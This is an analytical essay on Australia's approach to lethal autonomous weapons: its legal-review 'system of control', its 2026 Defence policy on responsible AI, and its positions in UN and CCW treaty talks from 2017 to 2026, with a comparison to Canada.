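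Even a rifle goes through several controls before a soldier fires it. A government decides to buy it, testers check that it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that its normal use is lawful. The army then trains the soldier and issues rules about when to shoot. The Australian paper divides this process into nine stages, which begin with the government's strategic priorities and include testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives. An evaluation after each action feeds lessons back into the other stages.

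Sanders concludes that, with the right design and limits on deployment, an autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after someone decides to deploy it. The loitering munition launched at six could therefore be under control in the Australian sense. Its designers might, for example, have blocked it from attacking wherever it could not properly assess the risk to civilians. In that case, it should not have attacked the launcher, because there was a house beside it.

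Sanders thinks this is more realistic than looking for control at a single point, and she has a good case, since a person who approves a strike in seconds may control less than the engineer who set the weapon's limits. But she also sees two weaknesses. The system largely describes what modern militaries already do, so they can easily adopt it without changing anything. It also spreads responsibility so widely that everyone may assume someone else is ensuring the law is followed. She calls it a "useful scaffold", to which Australia still has to add standards.

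### Changes after review, and the parliamentary inquiry

The commission's most serious technical objection was that after a weapon has passed review, its AI system may learn from new data in service, which can quickly make the review inaccurate. The commission drew on evidence given to a House of Lords inquiry.

Defence gave a partial answer, telling the committee that it reviews "materially modified" weapons as well as new ones. It can also lock a weapon's software before deployment to stop it learning in the field. But software needs updates, particularly when an enemy changes its tactics, and somebody has to decide which updates are material. Retraining a model on new images might change which vehicles it attacks without visibly altering the weapon. As early as 2016, the Article 36 group recommended ongoing reviews, with further ones when new evidence of harm appeared.

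The committee sided with Defence, concluding that humanitarian law, and Article 36 in particular, was "up to the task" of regulating AI in weapons. It also accepted Liivoja's view that state responsibility would apply where no individual was responsible. It urged Defence to keep meeting its obligations under Article 36, to develop ways of testing AI systems before they enter service, and to train personnel to understand the systems' limits.

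These conclusions carry less weight because the committee said only that the supporting evidence had persuaded it. It did not explain how a review would stay valid after a software update or take up the commission's proposal for a national definition. The Law and the Future of War Research Group at the University of Queensland, to which Liivoja belongs, had called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted". That criticism is compatible with the view that existing law is adequate, because Defence could still be applying it badly.

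Australia was also building the systems that these rules would govern. The Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre worked with UNSW Canberra on weapons that would recognise protected objects and signs of surrender. Defence developed the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft meant to help protect F-35 fighters, and the Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine. In early 2024 the commission could not tell from Defence's announcements whether either would count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

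### The 2026 Defence policy

Australia had not published any principles for responsible military AI when Sanders wrote in 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* set them out in March 2026. The policy covers AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in combat. It requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow a set of principles, such as reliability and the reduction of unintended harm, and adopt controls proportionate to the risk.

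Each AI system must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its actions and outcomes. The role passes to a different official as the system moves between stages, such as from acquisition into service, and Defence must document every handover. Examples include capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the Accountable Officer need not be the commander who launches the weapon. All officials remain accountable for their own contributions.

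For weapons, personnel must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether, and at what stage, an Article 36 review is necessary. Under the policy, this requirement applies throughout the technology's life, so an update may lead to a new review but does not automatically require one.

The policy does not require a person to approve each target. Under it, the Accountable Officer chooses an appropriate "control model", with examples ranging from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which machines work with one another. The policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". An officer could therefore approve the loitering munition launched at six, provided that the weapon was lawful, its risks were documented and its users were trained. If it then killed the family in the house, the policy would make it easier to establish who was accountable, but nobody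 would have been required to look at the house before the strike.

Some people in the armed forces want more specific rules. An article on The Cove, the Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a target recommended by an ally's AI. It argues that the policy sets out principles but does not yet define the standard for that decision, and it proposes a new Article 36 review when the model in such a system is updated, retrained or replaced. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* raises the opposite concern, that the duties of traceability and accountability may be difficult to apply to electronic warfare.

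## Australia's position in the UN talks, 2017 to 2026

A government can take at least four positions on autonomous weapons that sound alike in diplomatic speeches. It can support the ban the researchers asked for, which would make weapons without meaningful human control illegal. It can support a legally binding instrument, which might prohibit some weapons and regulate others, or merely restate existing law. It can insist that states discuss the subject only in the CCW. Or it can support voluntary norms, such as political declarations and guidelines, which states can ignore without breaking the law.

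A state that wants a ban also wants a binding instrument, but a state can want a binding instrument without wanting a ban. States with opposite aims insist on keeping the talks in the CCW. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. South Africa also warned against moving the talks elsewhere, but it wanted negotiations to begin. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, includes both speeches.

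Australia has supported the CCW talks and voluntary norms, and it opposed a ban when the researchers asked for one. Its position on a binding instrument is less clear, especially after 2023.

### Opposition to any treaty, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017 Australia's delegation rejected a "sweeping prohibition", which left open whether it might accept something narrower. By August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets, a weapon's critical functions. This was close to what the researchers wanted. According to Human Rights Watch's *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban*, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States "strongly opposed any new treaty" and suggested exploring the weapons' possible humanitarian benefits. The 88 participating states could agree only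 to recommend more talks in 2019.

Human Rights Watch's description of Australia's position fits the government's own statement of November 2018, in which it relied on existing law and national reviews. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban, however, and its wording may be harsher than an Australian diplomat's would have been. Australia opposed a treaty again in March 2019, at the session to which it brought its paper on the "system of control".

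Australia's opposition was not decisive in either year, because any other opponent could have blocked a negotiating mandate alone. The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile would have failed even if the government had done what the researchers asked.

The CCW's parties agreed on voluntary guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots*, a 2020 survey of 97 countries, describes Australia as seeing no need for a new treaty and as developing and testing various autonomous systems. In August 2020, SafeGround's *Australia Out of the Loop* reported that the government had acknowledged considerable risks but still considered a ban premature.

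SafeGround, which coordinates the Australian campaign against these weapons, published *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* after a September session of the GGE, while Scott Morrison was prime minister. SafeGround accused Australia of joining Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom in opposing language that would limit autonomy or suggest any prohibitions. It conceded that the delegation had offered "seemingly constructive suggestions" on less important wording.

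### The draft articles and the vote of 2023

In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE. The articles proposed prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". If SafeGround had described Australia's earlier position correctly, that position had changed, since Australia was now proposing prohibitions.

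It still fell far short of what the researchers had requested. Prohibitions based on existing law cover weapons that are already illegal to use, such as one that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Under such rules, the attack by the loitering munition launched at six might be illegal because of the family in the house next door, but not simply because no person had judged the target.

The United States has preferred voluntary guidelines, so the six governments may not have wanted a treaty, even though they used a treaty's format of articles. Australia also supported the 2023 American political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which Human Rights Watch criticised as a voluntary measure that provides no restraint.

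Pressure for a treaty increased that October, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new law. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2023), reported that Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. The General Assembly then adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Australia voted for it but said the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a treaty.

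The vote and the statement are consistent because the resolution did not start negotiations. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for the next year and asked Guterres to compile governments' views. A vote in favour therefore meant that a state wanted more discussion, so Australia's vote does not show that it supported a treaty.

### Geneva or New York

The Assembly's second resolution created a rival forum for talks. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, approved it by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The resolution provided for talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so if most states wanted a treaty, they could start negotiating one there without Russian or American consent.

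SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) names Australia among the states that tried to narrow the resolution's scope, but does not identify the changes they sought. When the New York talks opened on 12 May 2025, Australian diplomat Sean Minehan read a statement on behalf of 21 states, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. He warned that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

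The 21 states argued that the GGE already had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, and offered the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. Countries outside the CCW could attend as observers or join the convention. They saw the New York talks as useful for telling other UN members about the work in Geneva.

This is good evidence that Australia wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, but weak evidence of what it wanted the CCW to produce. The 21 states neither supported nor rejected a treaty. France, one of them, told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it would accept something else if views differed.

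There is a reasonable case for staying in Geneva. Singapore told the same meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons did not join it. But a process that works by consensus also lets one unwilling state block a decision. Australia had reason to know this, because in November 2025 the CCW's annual meeting was cut to a single day, which left time only to agree a procedural report.

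In a working paper submitted after that meeting, Australia (2025) complained of "obstructionist tactics" and insisted that they stop. It still believed that the CCW could deal with new weapons technologies, and promised to do all it could for "a successful GGE outcome". It did not say whether success would mean a treaty. This could mean that its position had softened since 2023, but the paper is weak evidence because it is short and deals mostly with landmines, reporting duties and the participation of observers.

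The General Assembly went a little further that year. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had 21 original sponsors, including New Zealand but not Australia or Canada. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

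### The rolling text

The CCW's parties had given the GGE a mandate in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines could work on the same draft. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced this draft, known as the rolling text, at the second session of 2024 and revised it repeatedly over the next two years.

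The last session began on 31 August 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, In den Bosch reminds delegates that they have the room for only 30 more hours and that their positions are already well known. The delegates adopted a report by consensus on 4 September.

It contains a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which settles what the group was discussing but is not a legal definition. That weakens one of Australia's reasons for calling a ban premature, the lack of an agreed definition. Delegates also agreed that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law. Italy's representative explained that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include deciding to launch a loitering munition hours before it attacks. The wording is therefore closer to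 Australia's "system of control" than to the researchers' standard.

States dropped several passages to reach consensus. Brazil regretted the loss of those on whether the weapons are reliable and predictable and whether people can trace the weapons' actions. The ICRC said that prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people had broad support but were not in the final text. Ireland was disappointed to lose a passage on legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. This omission is awkward for any state that relies on such reviews, as Australia does. The United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

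The text nevertheless had a large following as a starting point for negotiations. In Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the campaign's monitoring team traces its growth:

- By the end of 2025, 46 states had supported negotiations on the basis of the text.
- Another 26 did so at the March 2026 session, partly through a statement by the African Group.
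- Four more joined at the final session, when Brazil spoke for 47 countries.

In total, 76 states had endorsed versions of the text, including 70 that belong to the CCW, a majority of its parties. Those versions predated the final cuts, so the number does not measure support for the weaker text that the group adopted. It also measures something different from the monitors' count of 130 states that support a binding instrument in general, since some of the 76 had not explicitly called for one.

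### Australia in 2026

Only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil spoke more often than Australia at the March session of these talks, according to Automated Decision Research. Australia also helped pay for ten delegates to attend the final session under a sponsorship programme, which fits its wish to bring more countries into the convention.

A single objection would have blocked the September report, so Australia accepted, or at least tolerated, a non-binding set of elements that might later go into a treaty. It is unclear whether Australia is one of the 76 states that would negotiate on the basis of the text, or what it argued in the March and August–September sessions. In its 2025 working paper, Australia did not endorse the text as a basis for negotiation.

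At the preparatory meeting in September, states could say what should come next. New Zealand asked for a clear mandate to negotiate and said it favoured a legally binding instrument. It argued that simply renewing the old mandate would not be adequate. The United States wanted more time for detailed legal and technical work, perhaps in subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United Kingdom hoped for a new mandate with broad support but did not ask for negotiations. Australia and Canada did not speak in that sitting, although delegations could make general statements the day before.

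In October, New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in formally proposing negotiations on a new protocol, but Australia did not. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that has criticised the slow progress of the talks.

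On 29 October the First Committee voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". This was a clearer test than the 2023 vote, because a state that still thought it was too early to negotiate would have had good reason to abstain. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so Australia did not follow its main ally in voting no. Australia most likely voted in favour, since few states abstained or stayed away, but its vote is unconfirmed. A vote in favour would not have committed it to a ban or a treaty, because the resolution did not say that the instrument must be binding.

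### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. They considered a compromise draft mandate from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons. It provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations in one year.

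The text then weakened in stages, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed. Some delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. The states that wanted a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

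At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither, and the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states are to do so by 2028.

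The change of verb matters less than it may seem. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty, but states had already decided to draft a convention. In the CCW, states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and they removed the only words that described its content. Any party can still prevent it from becoming a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

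Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. The evidence against Russia is stronger, because Løvold links it to specific objections in the final hours. Løvold describes a more general effort by the United States to weaken the text, and says other states made concessions to satisfy it. Much of this happened behind closed doors, and Løvold relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

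Australia does not appear in this account, and it is unclear what its delegation said at the conference, but it did not block the outcome. The new mandate keeps the work in the CCW, requires consensus and leaves the instrument's nature open, which all suits the position Australia presented for the 21 states in May 2025. This does not show that Australia argued for the weaker wording, because France had supported the same statement and was willing to negotiate.

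### The Canadian comparison

Canada gives a rough idea of how much might have changed if Australia's government had answered the researchers more favourably. It is unclear how Justin Trudeau's government replied to the Canadian version of the letter, but in December 2019 Trudeau instructed his foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Australia's government had rejected that goal less than two years earlier.

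The instruction had little visible effect on Canada's diplomacy. Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey listed 30 countries that had called for a ban, and Canada was not among them. Its officials had not supported a new treaty, though Canada said it had "no plans to ever acquire" such weapons. It then joined Australia in the draft articles of 2023 and the statement of May 2025. Like Australia, it was not among the seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026.

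One explanation is that "advancing efforts" is a loose instruction that a minister can satisfy by taking part in talks. Another is that both countries wanted to stay close to the United States, but alliance with Washington did not rule out support for a treaty, since Belgium, a NATO member like Canada, was one of the seven.
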